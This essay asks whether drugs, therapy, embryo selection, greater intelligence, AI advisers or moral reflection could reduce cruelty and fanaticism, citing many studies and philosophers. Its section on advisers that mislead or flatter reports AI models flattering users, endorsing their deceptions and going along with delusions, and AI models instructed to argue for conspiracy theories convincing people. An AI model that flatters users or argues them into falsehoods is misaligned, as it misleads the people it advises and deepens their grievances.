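A drug that raises serotonin can make people more reluctant to hurt others for money. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks would go to either the volunteer or an anonymous stranger. They were mildly painful, and at the end the researchers carried out one choice picked by a computer.

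The researchers measured each person's reluctance as a number between 0 and 1, called κ (kappa). Leaving aside an adjustment for people's dislike of losses, the value of a deal is (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks. Someone with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a small profit. For anyone else, the deal is worth taking only if it pays more than κ/(1 − κ) per shock, an amount that rises with κ.

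On placebo, volunteers wanted an average of 44p for each shock to the stranger and 35p for each shock to themselves. On citalopram they wanted 73p and 60p, and over the whole session they chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger. Volunteers sometimes had to act to increase the pain and sometimes to reduce it, and the researchers concluded from this that the drug had not produced the result merely by making people slower to act. Because both prices rose by a similar proportion, citalopram seems to have made people mind pain more in general, without making them care more about strangers.

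Another 86 volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. On the placebo, people again wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Levodopa removed most of that difference, and those who took it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than those on the placebo. Drugs can evidently shift people's regard for others in either direction, at least for a few hours.

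The experiment could not have detected a change in sadism. More shocks always came with more money, so a person who didn't care about the stranger's pain and one who enjoyed it would both have taken every deal. A sadist's κ would be below zero, because he would give up money to deliver a shock. Citalopram might raise it to zero, making him indifferent to the stranger's pain, or it might not affect him.

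### Sertraline for violent men

*Reducing impulsivity in repeat violent offenders* describes an early trial of a similar antidepressant, sertraline. Of the 34 people with violent records who started taking it, 20 completed three months. Their anger scores fell by 63% and their impulsivity scores by 35%. These results looked very promising, but everyone took the drug, so the trial couldn't show how much they would have improved without it.

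A much larger Australian trial followed, reported in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025). It enrolled 630 men who had at least two convictions for violence and scored high on impulsiveness. All took sertraline for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 319 to continue and 311 to switch to an identical placebo.

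Over the next year, 22.6% of the men on sertraline and 22.5% of those on the placebo committed a violent offence that led to a conviction. The data are consistent with sertraline reducing the risk by as much as 25% or increasing it by as much as 34%. Anger and irritability scores fell by about 25 points in both groups, from a typical starting score of 72. Only about four in ten men answered those questions, but the similar falls suggest that the drug did not cause much of the improvement seen in the early trial.

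By the tenth week only 58% of the men were taking their pills on most days, and by the end of the year about a quarter were. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering sertraline to violent men than about the effect of taking it. It is still some evidence against Buhler's suggestion that scarcity makes people sadistic by lowering their serotonin, since a drug that raises serotonin should then have made at least some of these men less violent.

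Domestic violence may be an exception. Over two years, 28.2% of the men on sertraline committed a domestic violence offence, compared with 35.7% of those on the placebo. Butler and colleagues suggest that the drug may calm the strong emotional reactions behind many attacks at home. However, they added the two-year comparison after the trial, and the difference at one year could easily have been due to chance. About half of these offences were not legally violent, because the category includes damaging property and breaching protection orders.

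Support from staff may have helped the men more than the pills did. Nurses and psychologists phoned them every week, saw them every month, ran a 24-hour crisis line and helped them find housing and work. Among men who began the four-week introduction but never entered the main trial, 32.9% committed a violent offence within a year, far more than in the placebo group. After adjusting for differences in criminal record, psychiatric history and anger, *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) estimated that men in the placebo group each committed 0.19 fewer violent offences in the first year than the men who never entered, and 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences.

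Dropout was not random, though. Of the 166 men who never entered the main trial, 75 had lost contact with the staff and 26 had lost interest. Men who cannot keep an appointment may have more chaotic lives in ways that no statistical adjustment captures. If the support did help, that would favour the conditions view, because a rich society could afford to have a nurse phone every violent man once a week.

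These results provide little evidence about sadism. The trial recruited only impulsive men, which excluded calculating sadists, and the researchers did not ask whether participants enjoyed hurting people. A drug that reduced only impulsiveness might even make a cruel man more dangerous by giving him the self-control he lacked.

### Talking, practising and stimulating the brain

Psychotherapists have tried to treat psychopathy, which is closer to sadism than impulsiveness is. Ribeiro da Silva, Maçãs de Carvalho and Garofalo (2024), in *Treatment of youth and adults with psychopathic traits detained in forensic settings*, searched for studies that compared specialised therapy with the usual treatment and found only five. Four of these covered 653 young people. Two of the four measured changes in psychopathic traits, and the traits fell further with specialised therapy in only one of those two.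 In the only study of adults, which had 64 participants, treated offenders were no less likely to reoffend, but their later crimes were less serious. That study did not assess whether their traits had changed.

Gains from treatment can also fade. *Identification of treatment elements for adolescents with callous unemotional traits* describes a study of young people who showed unusually little guilt or concern for others. Those who scored highest on these traits improved right after treatment, but the longer-term change was too small to distinguish from chance.

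*A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* describes a single, more hopeful case of a patient in a Dutch forensic institution who had suffered extreme abuse as a child. Over four years of intensive therapy, the patient's score on the main psychopathy checklist fell from 27 to 14, and the part of the score that covers coldness and lack of remorse fell from 7 to 1. If the improvement was genuine, even the emotional core of psychopathy can sometimes change. But a detained patient has good reason to appear remorseful, and there was no untreated patient for comparison.

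Stimulating the brain through the skull with magnets or weak currents has modest effects on healthy people. *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation* (Camara, Sergiou and colleagues, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies. Stimulation meant to excite the brain improved outcomes such as empathy, guilt and the wish to help by about a third of a standard deviation. More than 90% of the studies used healthy adults, and the only one with psychopathic participants found no effect.

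Practice at being agreeable might work too. SMU's *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits* describes psychologist Nathan Hudson's four-month study of more than 460 students, whose average age was 20. The students chose which traits they wanted to change and received matching tasks. Tasks for becoming more agreeable included giving charity money they would normally spend on themselves and asking a stranger about their life. These agreeableness tasks were associated with declines in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, even among students who had said they wanted more of those traits.

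However, the students rated themselves every week, and someone who has just spent a week doing good deeds may feel obliged to report being kinder. The students also chose their own goals, so those who did the kindness tasks may have been more ready to change than the rest. Hudson did not measure sadism or spite. Giving to charity might teach a selfish student to think of others, but it's much less clear that it would stop a sadist from enjoying other people's pain.

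### Should anyone try?

Philosophers have debated moral enhancement even though no treatment yet works. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started much of the debate in 2008 with *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*. They argued that making people cleverer without making them morally better could be disastrous, because doing great harm is much easier than doing great good. Almost any driver could kill several people this afternoon, for example, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Scientific progress keeps making more destructive weapons available to small groups, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress and enable more people to use its results.

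Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would release a deadly engineered virus if they could. If 10,000 people have the skill, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them would do it. If cognitive enhancement gives the skill to 10 million people, about ten of them would. Moral enhancement would then have to make such people a thousand times rarer to bring the risk back to 1%. Making the average person a little kinder would not achieve that if the treatment missed the few who are extremely malicious.

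Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that Persson and Savulescu's reasoning leaves humanity stuck. Nobody yet knows how to make people morally better, and finding out will take a lot of the scientific progress they fear cognitive enhancement would speed up.

John Harris made a different objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), arguing that if a drug made it impossible for people to do wrong, they would lose their freedom and there would be no virtue in doing right. He quoted Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans able to stand "though free to fall". Harris also doubted that anyone could remove bad feelings without damaging good ones, since a strong dislike of someone may be a proper response to what that person has done.

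Harris and Sarah Chan had already raised a related worry about an earlier experiment by Crockett and other colleagues, in which citalopram, a drug that acts on serotonin, made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several in imaginary dilemmas. They questioned whether this was a moral improvement, because the right act sometimes harms someone.

Harris put more trust in reasoning. Racism, for example, usually involves false beliefs about other people, which education can correct. On this view, cognitive enhancement is one of the best kinds of moral enhancement.

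Persson and Savulescu answered that kind people are no less free than cruel ones. A woman who has never wanted to torture a cat still chooses how to treat her cat, and a drug that gave a cruel man her feelings would leave him as free as she is. They went further and imagined a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's mind and changes a person's intention only when they are about to do something terrible, such as murder. They conceded that the machine would take away some freedom, but thought the loss would be worth it to prevent the murders.

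Thomas Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement* (2008), defended a more modest treatment that weakens emotions that interfere with good motives, such as a violent impulse or an aversion to people of another race. A man who hates his own violent impulses may well be freer without them, because he can then act as he thinks he should. Douglas's defence is most convincing when the person being treated already wants to change.

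The freedom objection is strongest against something like the God Machine and weak against a drug that only makes cruelty less enjoyable. Harris's trust in reasoning looks least justified in the case of sadism. A racist may be mistaken about the people he hates, and reasoning could correct him, but a sadist can know exactly how much his victim is suffering and enjoy it for that reason, without being mistaken about anything.

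### Who would take the cure?

Persson and Savulescu suggested that a safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, like schooling, because the people who need it most are the least likely to want it. Whether cruel people would want it depends on how they regard their own motives. Some may be ashamed of their cruel urges and glad to lose them, while others may endorse those urges and think of empathy as weakness.

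No survey seems to have measured how many sadists would give up their sadism, but some data exist on related traits. Dolan (2021), in *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments*, describes a study of 497 American adults, about half of whom screened positive for a personality disorder. Most participants did not want to change their personality. About 23% wanted to become more antagonistic, in the study's sense of manipulative, deceitful and grandiose, whereas only 8% wanted to feel more negative emotions such as insecurity.

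For many traits, people who lack a good quality are the most eager to gain it, but earlier research summarised in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) found a different pattern for dark traits. People who scored high on psychopathy or narcissism were no keener to lose the trait than people who scored low, and those who scored high on Machiavellianism tended to want even more of it. Similarly, most of Hudson's high scorers did not want to become less narcissistic or psychopathic.

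People can want to keep a trait without admiring it. In a study of 417 students reported by PsyPost, students with darker traits judged those traits less harshly than others did, but still did not find them likeable. Hudson's high scorers often wanted to become more agreeable, although most also wanted more Machiavellianism. He guesses that they would like to be kind but see manipulation as a useful way to get what they want. A programme advertised as making people kinder may therefore attract some who would refuse one advertised as making them less ruthless.

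If people keep a dark trait because it is useful, better conditions could make them more willing to give it up. One participant in the study Dolan describes admitted that antagonism had damaged personal relationships, but said that being aggressive was "integral to getting ahead" in a highly competitive job. If machines did that job, this reason to stay aggressive would disappear, although the participant might still want to get ahead in politics or in a sports club.

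People who want something for its own sake have a different reason to refuse a treatment that would end that want. In a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill if he took it. A man who wants his enemies to suffer for its own sake can reason the same way. Once cured, he would stop making them suffer, so by his present standards the cure would be a loss.

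Voluntary treatment would reduce the number of cruel people but raise the share who endorse their cruelty. Suppose 100 people have strong cruel urges, and 60 regret them while 40 endorse them. If only the 60 take a treatment, and it works for half of them, 70 cruel people are left. The 40 who endorse their urges now make up 57% of the group, up from 40%.

Courts could order convicted offenders to accept treatment, and some might comply, but nobody could order a dictator to accept it. Even in the sertraline trial, most volunteers gave up within a year, though they were paid to attend and had a nurse to encourage them.

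### Selecting against malevolence

Genetic selection avoids the problem of refusal because it happens before there is anyone to refuse. Althaus and Baumann argue that if people start using genetic enhancement to produce exceptionally intelligent children, they should also select against malevolence, because the risks from a brilliant sadist would outweigh any plausible benefit. They do not recommend genetic enhancement as such.

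In the simplest form of genetic selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs and gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The parents avoid any embryo whose score for dark traits is above, say, the 99th percentile. This would hardly change the average level of these traits in the population. Althaus and Baumann see that as an advantage, because a little narcissism or Machiavellianism may be useful in some roles, and people who are too trusting are easy to exploit. A more powerful method would turn cells from the chosen embryos into new eggs and sperm, and repeat the selection over several generations in the laboratory. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann cited a forecast that this method was more than a decade away.

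Rejecting the embryos with the highest genetic scores for a dark trait would only modestly reduce the number of people with extreme levels of it. Suppose a score accounts for 10% of the variation in the trait, both the score and the trait follow a bell curve, and all parents replace the top-scoring 1% of embryos with others. Only about 6 in every 100 rejected embryos would have grown up to be in the top 1% for the trait, and the number of such people would fall by about 5%. Even with a score that accounted for 40% of the variation, which would capture most or all of the genetic influence on a typical personality trait, the number would fall by only about 20%.

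Building a good score is also difficult, because researchers have to measure the trait in many people. If they use questionnaires, clever and malicious people can lie, and the score will partly pick out genes for being honest about one's faults. If they use prisoners diagnosed with psychopathy, it will partly pick out genes for impulsiveness. Althaus and Baumann raise the same problem with brain scans, which might one day reveal pleasure at another's pain. Scientists would have to calibrate the scans on known psychopaths, who are probably unlike the ones who never get caught.

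Genes that affect one dark trait tend to affect others. Althaus and Baumann mostly welcome this, because selecting against psychopathy should also reduce Machiavellianism and increase kindness. But the twin study they rely on did not test whether sadism shares those genes. If it does, it would be hard to remove sadism without changing other traits.

Althaus and Baumann also propose better tests for people who seek great power, comparable to the checks for a top-secret security clearance, in which investigators interview former spouses and colleagues. Such tests could keep cruel people out of the positions where they would do most harm, though they would not make anyone kinder. Althaus and Baumann would also test the people whose judgements guide the training of advanced AI. But mistakes would be common. If 10 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent and a test correctly classifies 90% of the malevolent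 candidates and 90% of the rest, it will catch 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flag 99 others.

A government could abuse either tool. It could declare its opponents psychopaths based on a test that nobody else may inspect. Althaus and Baumann fear even more that a regime would label rebelliousness an "antisocial tendency" and select against it, producing a population that would never resist. Democracies might prevent this, but they are also where a ruler like Stalin is least likely to come to power. Wherever selection began, it would change only people not yet born, so unselected adults would stay in charge for the first two decades while those children grew up.

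## Whether greater intelligence and better information make people kinder

Embryo selection would not change anyone alive today, but adults can already get advice from an AI, and drugs or devices may one day raise their intelligence. If John Harris was right to trust reasoning, either could make people kinder, because clearer thinking might correct the false beliefs that lead them to hate. But sadists need not hold false beliefs, so they would become kinder only if intelligence also weakened their wish to hurt others.

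### Are clever people less cruel?

Psychologists have proposed opposite links between intelligence and the "dark" traits of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that gifted people are more exploitative because they can avoid the usual consequences of behaving badly. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less gifted people turn to manipulation because they struggle to succeed in other ways. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested both ideas on 48 samples with 10,313 people. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither hypothesis.

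O'Boyle and his co-authors left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, who include many of the most psychopathic people. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) included them and still found a correlation of only −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy across 27,094 people. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, Michels's meta-analysis of 143 studies, found a correlation of −0.075 for psychopathy and about 0.02 each for narcissism and Machiavellianism. The small negative link comes mainly from the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. Superficial charm, grandiosity and manipulation seem to be unrelated to intelligence.

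Some analyses have found stronger correlations between intelligence and dark traits. When Michels pooled the raw scores of 966 people from seven studies, the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.32. Most of the seven studies individually showed about −0.1, so much of the larger figure must reflect differences between the groups tested. The research website Clearer Thinking found a correlation of −0.24 between intelligence and sadism among 701 people, but could not explain why its results for dark traits were stronger than those of the meta-analyses. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* cites a newer meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones that links Machiavellianism to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

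A correlation of −0.075 means that intelligence accounts for about half of 1% of the variation in psychopathy. Even a link this weak can matter at the extremes. If intelligence itself reduces psychopathy and scores follow a bell curve, raising everyone's IQ by 30 points would lower average psychopathy by only 0.15 standard deviations, but it would reduce the number of people above today's cutoff for the top 1% by about a third.

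Nobody knows whether the first of those assumptions is true, because the studies compared different people rather than making anyone cleverer. Abuse or a head injury in childhood could lower a person's test scores and make them more callous. Since the link is mainly with impulsiveness, a psychopath whose IQ rose by 30 points might plan his cruelty better and still enjoy it. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more intelligent people were less likely to break the law, but they may have obeyed it because they could foresee prison.

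If a dark trait is unrelated to intelligence, one person in 10,000 will be in the top 1% for both, or 800,000 of the world's eight billion people. Enhancing everyone's intelligence would then leave as many cruel people as before, and all of them would be more capable.

### Did better reasoning make the world less violent?

Intelligence might still make whole societies kinder, even if clever people are no kinder than others. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that it has. Europe's murder rate fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth, and most countries abolished slavery and punishment by torture. Intelligence test scores also rose, and by Pinker's figures an average teenager of 2011 would have scored 130 in 1910, when the average was 100. The gains were mostly in abstract reasoning, such as seeing what a pound and an inch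 have in common.

Pinker thinks reasoning reduces violence partly by discrediting the excuses for it. People who stop believing that heretics go to hell, or that Jews poison wells, lose a reason to kill them. He also thinks it pushes people towards impartiality. If I ask you not to hurt me, I have to give you a reason, and the same reason applies when I am about to hurt you. As evidence, he notes that better reasoners commit fewer violent crimes, cooperate more in experimental games and are less racist.

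The argument about impartiality works only if, as Pinker specifies, people care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it. A ruler whom nobody can hurt has no more reason to be impartial than to support a law against sabotage. Other people may accept a rule against cruelty and still want to break it. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why people would agree to restrain their cruelty than of why they would stop wanting to be cruel.

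Most of the fall in European murder rates came before 1900, so the twentieth-century rise in intelligence test scores cannot explain it. Growing literacy might, but so might stronger states and courts, which would have made murder riskier without making people kinder.

Another critic, quoted in the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, objects that many Enlightenment thinkers of the early twentieth century supported eugenics, and that both Nazis and Marxist-Leninists claimed the authority of science. Aaronson considers this kind of criticism a hostile mistranslation of what Pinker says. The examples show that education does not always prevent cruelty, though they do not refute a claim about averages. Hezbollah's fighters and the Islamic State's foreign recruits also tended to have more schooling than their peers.

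Pinker also believes that people who thought they were doing right have killed more people than conquerors and robbers have. If so, better reasoning might prevent many killings, provided it can change the beliefs that make them seem right.

### Clever partisans

People sometimes use their intelligence to defend a belief they want to hold instead of testing it against the evidence, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. This can serve a person's interests. One voter's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, so he loses little by being wrong, but he may lose friends if he disagrees with them. If clever people are better at defending the beliefs their friends expect of them, cognitive enhancement could deepen hatreds between groups.

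Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this idea in 2013 with 1,111 American adults. They measured each person's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed everyone the results of an invented study. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 patients who did not use it got better and 21 got worse.

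About three patients improved for each one who got worse with the cream, compared with about five without it, so the patients who used the cream did worse. Most people instead notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers showed that the cream helped. They also presented the numbers as counts of cities where crime had risen or fallen, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

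Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% found the right answer when the problem was about skin cream, but only 57% did when it was about guns. Party made no difference in the skin cream version. In the gun version, liberal Democrats did better when the numbers showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the numbers showed the opposite.

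Numeracy widened this gap. Kahan and his co-authors used a statistical model to compare people who answered three of the nine numeracy questions correctly with people who answered seven. Among the less numerate, partisans whose side the correct answer favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans on the other side. Among the more numerate, the difference was 45 points. The 20-point increase has a margin of error of 16 points either way.

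The researchers think numerate people did the harder calculation only when the obvious answer was unwelcome. Highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to answer correctly when the data favoured the gun ban. When the data went against it, the difference was only 11 points, which could be due to chance.

*Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) argues that this explanation is not one of motivated reasoning, because people's motives affect whether they do the calculation but do not bias how they do it. Numerate people who did the calculation read the table correctly, even if they did it because they disliked their first answer. Those who got it wrong had stopped before doing it. If that is right, enhancement would not make people better at twisting the evidence, and an adviser who got them to check the answers they liked might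 remove much of the bias.

### What later experiments found

Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the widening gap. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six that did not, and three that got mixed results. One of the six failures is Connor, Sullivan and colleagues' *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*. Another, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar problems about the pandemic and found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a Swedish experiment about immigration and crime, Lind and colleagues found that numeracy even protected people against bias.

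Kahan and a co-author replied that these teams might have failed because they used small samples of easily recruited people. Stagnaro and his co-authors therefore tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. They used Kahan's numbers and five topics, including gun control, illegal immigration and taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their party. More numerate people were more accurate, and numeracy helped them just as much when the correct answer went against their party. On gun control, the effect of party was 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the pattern Kahan found, though the difference between the two halves could be due to chance.

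The new results are more encouraging for cognitive enhancement, because greater ability brought people on both sides closer to the facts, though it did not narrow the gap between them. Suppose 50% of people read a table correctly when they like the answer and 41% when they don't. If enhancement raises both figures by 20 points, far more people will read the table correctly, but the gap between the parties will still be 9 points.

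*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence* (McKenna and Dunning, 2024) reports a similar pattern in three studies of 2,799 people. The political bias was unrelated to numeracy, and training in statistics did not reduce it. People who liked the correct answer gave it more often, but because they accepted any convenient argument for it, not because they had found a valid one. People who hate a minority may reason the same way, replacing a refuted argument with another for the same conclusion.

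The psychologist Keith Stanovich and his colleagues had already found that intelligent people are about as biased towards their own side as anyone else. In one of their experiments, American students read about a German car that was eight times as likely as a family car to kill people in another vehicle, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that an American car, the Ford Explorer, was just as dangerous, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher test scores were just as biased as those with lower ones. The same was true of all 15 policy questions on which the researchers found such a bias. (Students differ less in ability than the general public, which makes a link harder to detect.)

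Open-minded thinking does not seem to help much either. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews several studies in which people who scored high on it favoured their own side about as much as others did. Researchers have so far had little success in finding a kind of person who resists this bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* compared the bias with 15 measures of individual differences and found no reliable link with any of them.

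Intelligence does help when people are told to ignore their own opinions. In logic puzzles with this instruction, brighter people are better at accepting a valid argument whose conclusion they know is false. They seem able to set their beliefs aside but rarely think to do so without a reminder. Courts give jurors such reminders, and AI advisers could do the same for anyone willing to listen.

### Arguing with an AI

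Conspiracy theories are a harder test than tables of numbers, because people often hold on to them for years and many blame a hated group. In experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and an AI model then argued with them about that evidence. On average their belief fell by about a fifth, and it was still lower two months later. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports the effects as 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, which are unusually large for an attempt to change someone's mind.

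*Just the Facts* also examined why the conversations work. The AI remained persuasive when it admitted it was trying to persuade, when its replies were half as long, and even when it sent a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. Its effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told it to persuade people without facts or arguments. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy seemed to matter less than evidence that answered the person's own reasons.

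Whether the adviser is a machine seems to matter little. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the AI was persuasive even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* goes further and concludes that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are machines.

These results count against the view that motivated reasoning alone explains belief in conspiracy theories. If people believed them only because they wanted to, a list of facts would hardly change their minds. Perhaps many of them had never met anyone with the knowledge and patience to answer their particular arguments. AI could give everyone such answers at almost no cost.

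But correcting one belief does little to change the habit of suspicion. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracies about the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, even when there was still little evidence to draw on. A month later, however, the people who had talked to the AI were no less likely than others to see a conspiracy behind a mass shooting at a church. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was barely statistically significant. It shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up. Even if corrections last for years, a hate movement could outpace them by producing a new slander every month.

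These experiments mainly measured belief, which can fall without any change in ill will. Suppose 200 people believe that a minority kidnaps children. The story made 120 of them hate the minority, while the other 80 hated it already and welcomed the story as an excuse. If an AI persuades half of each group that the story is false, 100 people stop believing it, but at most 60 stop hating the minority. To learn whether facts reduce hatred, researchers would also have to measure, before and after the conversation, how much people want to harm the minority.

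Distrust also limits how well AI can correct false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. Fanatics are likely to see any AI that disagrees with them as biased, particularly if people they regard as enemies built it. The people in the conspiracy experiments had also agreed to a conversation, which a fanatic who regards doubt as a sin might refuse.

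### Advisers that mislead or flatter

An AI can use the same skill to correct false beliefs or to create them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants in four studies named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued for or against it. The AI could convince people that such theories were true. Conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes, and participants wrote about 120 words each. The AI wrote between 820 and 2,580 words on average, making more claims than most people could check in that time.

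These participants were undecided, so the results do not show that an AI could convert a firm opponent. But undecided people are the ones a hate movement needs to win over. A government or party that controlled a popular AI could give it instructions like those in these studies, which would increase hatred even though citizens had a better-informed adviser than any earlier generation.

An AI can also strengthen hatred when nobody intends it to, by telling users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because it had made the model too flattering. Journalists and psychiatrists have described more serious cases of chatbots going along with users' delusions, but such reports cannot show how often this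 happens or whether the users would have got worse anyway.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In one experiment, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again.

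Their preference for the flattering version makes AI less likely to correct people's hatreds. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers chose an AI that disagreed with the participants. In ordinary life people choose their own, and companies have an incentive to offer the kind people prefer. Someone in a feud could try different AIs until he found one that shared his view of his enemy. Developers can train models to flatter less, and users who want the truth can ask for criticism, but people who are sure they are right have the least reason to ask.

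### Which hatreds depend on a mistake

Facts should help most when a person hates someone because of a specific false belief, does not need that belief to keep his friends, and is willing to hear the other side. They may help a villager who blames a witch for his child's fever, if his neighbours have doubts too. If the whole village believes in the witch, he has more to lose by changing his mind, and persuading many people at once would work better. Wealth might also help, because someone who breaks with his group may now lose work and customers as well as friends, and in a rich world he would at least not go hungry.

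Better information could also soften rivalries that rest on the belief that one person can gain wealth only at another's expense, though not rivalries over rank. A sadist might use better information to learn what hurts his victims most.

The desire for retribution depends on beliefs about who did what. Better information would clear innocent people whom a mob or a court has wrongly accused, but it would also expose guilty people who now escape notice. If AI could search every message and financial record for evidence of fraud, abuse and betrayal, people who want wrongdoers to suffer might correctly identify many more of them.

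## Whether moral reflection dissolves fanatical convictions

A man can learn from better information that his enemy is innocent, but not whether a guilty enemy ought to suffer, or for how long. To decide that, he has to examine his own aims. Optimists hope that anyone who did so for long enough would give up the cruel ones.

More time to think could change some cruel aims but not others. Some believers have never asked themselves whether sinners deserve eternal pain, and reflection could change their minds. Others think about it carefully but treat their scripture as beyond question, and more time would perhaps change some of them. It may also be possible to question everything and still want the pain. More reflection would not change that aim, and philosophers disagree about whether holding it has to involve an error.

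### Hare's fanatic

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who had worked on the Burma railway as a prisoner of the Japanese, wanted a way to settle moral questions by reason. He built his argument on two claims about the word "ought", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*. Someone who says a person ought to do something is giving an instruction and must want people to follow it. The instruction must also cover everyone in the same situation, including the speaker.

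Suppose Ann owes money to Ben, Ben owes money to Carl, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If Ben just decides to have Ann locked up, Hare's argument may not apply to him. But if Ben says that he *ought* to have her locked up, he accepts a principle under which Carl should lock up Ben. Ben doesn't want that, so he can't sincerely accept the principle. He couldn't accept it even if he paid off his debt, because he would still have to agree that someone should lock him up if he were ever in Ann's position.

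In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare admitted that a person he called a fanatic could escape this argument. A creditor, for example, might believe so strongly that debtors deserve a hard time that he would accept prison for himself. *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) gives the example of a Nazi so committed to the cause that he would call for his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew. The Nazi applies his principle to everyone, including himself, so he breaks neither of Hare's rules. A desire for retribution can pass the same test. A believer who wants sinners to suffer forever may sincerely say that he would deserve it too if he abandoned the faith.

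Hare later tried to close this gap by revising his argument. In the new version, anyone making a moral judgement must imagine being each of the people it affects and give their preferences the same weight as his own. The Nazi's ideal then counts as one more preference. If he lets it override his victims' stronger preferences because it is his, he is guilty of a kind of egoism.

This version depends on how many Nazis there are. Suppose a victim's wish to live has a strength of 1,000, and each Nazi's wish for him to die has a strength of 10. A single Nazi would have to give way, but 101 Nazis have a combined strength of 1,010, so the argument would favour killing the victim. Hare could avoid this result by counting only what people want for their own lives, which would exclude the Nazis' wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers restrictions of this sort and finds them awkward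 for Hare, because he claimed to derive his theory from the logic of moral words. It is hard to see how the meaning of "ought" could determine which preferences to leave out.

Hare also accepted that anyone can avoid the argument by making no moral judgements. This is easy for a sadist, who only has to say what he enjoys, but not open to a fanatic, who insists that he is right. Moral argument therefore has more force with fanatics than with sadists, though it may still fail with a fanatic who would accept his own punishment.

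### The ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined a purer case of cruelty in a 1999 article about the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Korsgaard argues that people who value anything must also value their own humanity, because their capacity to choose is what gives their aims any worth. She concludes that consistency requires them to value the humanity of others too. Gibbard tested this argument on an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor whose overriding aim is to make others suffer. This Caligula has his facts right, and his aims are perfectly consistent. He could tell Korsgaard that he values his own choices because they are his, and that he can consistently care nothing for anyone else's.

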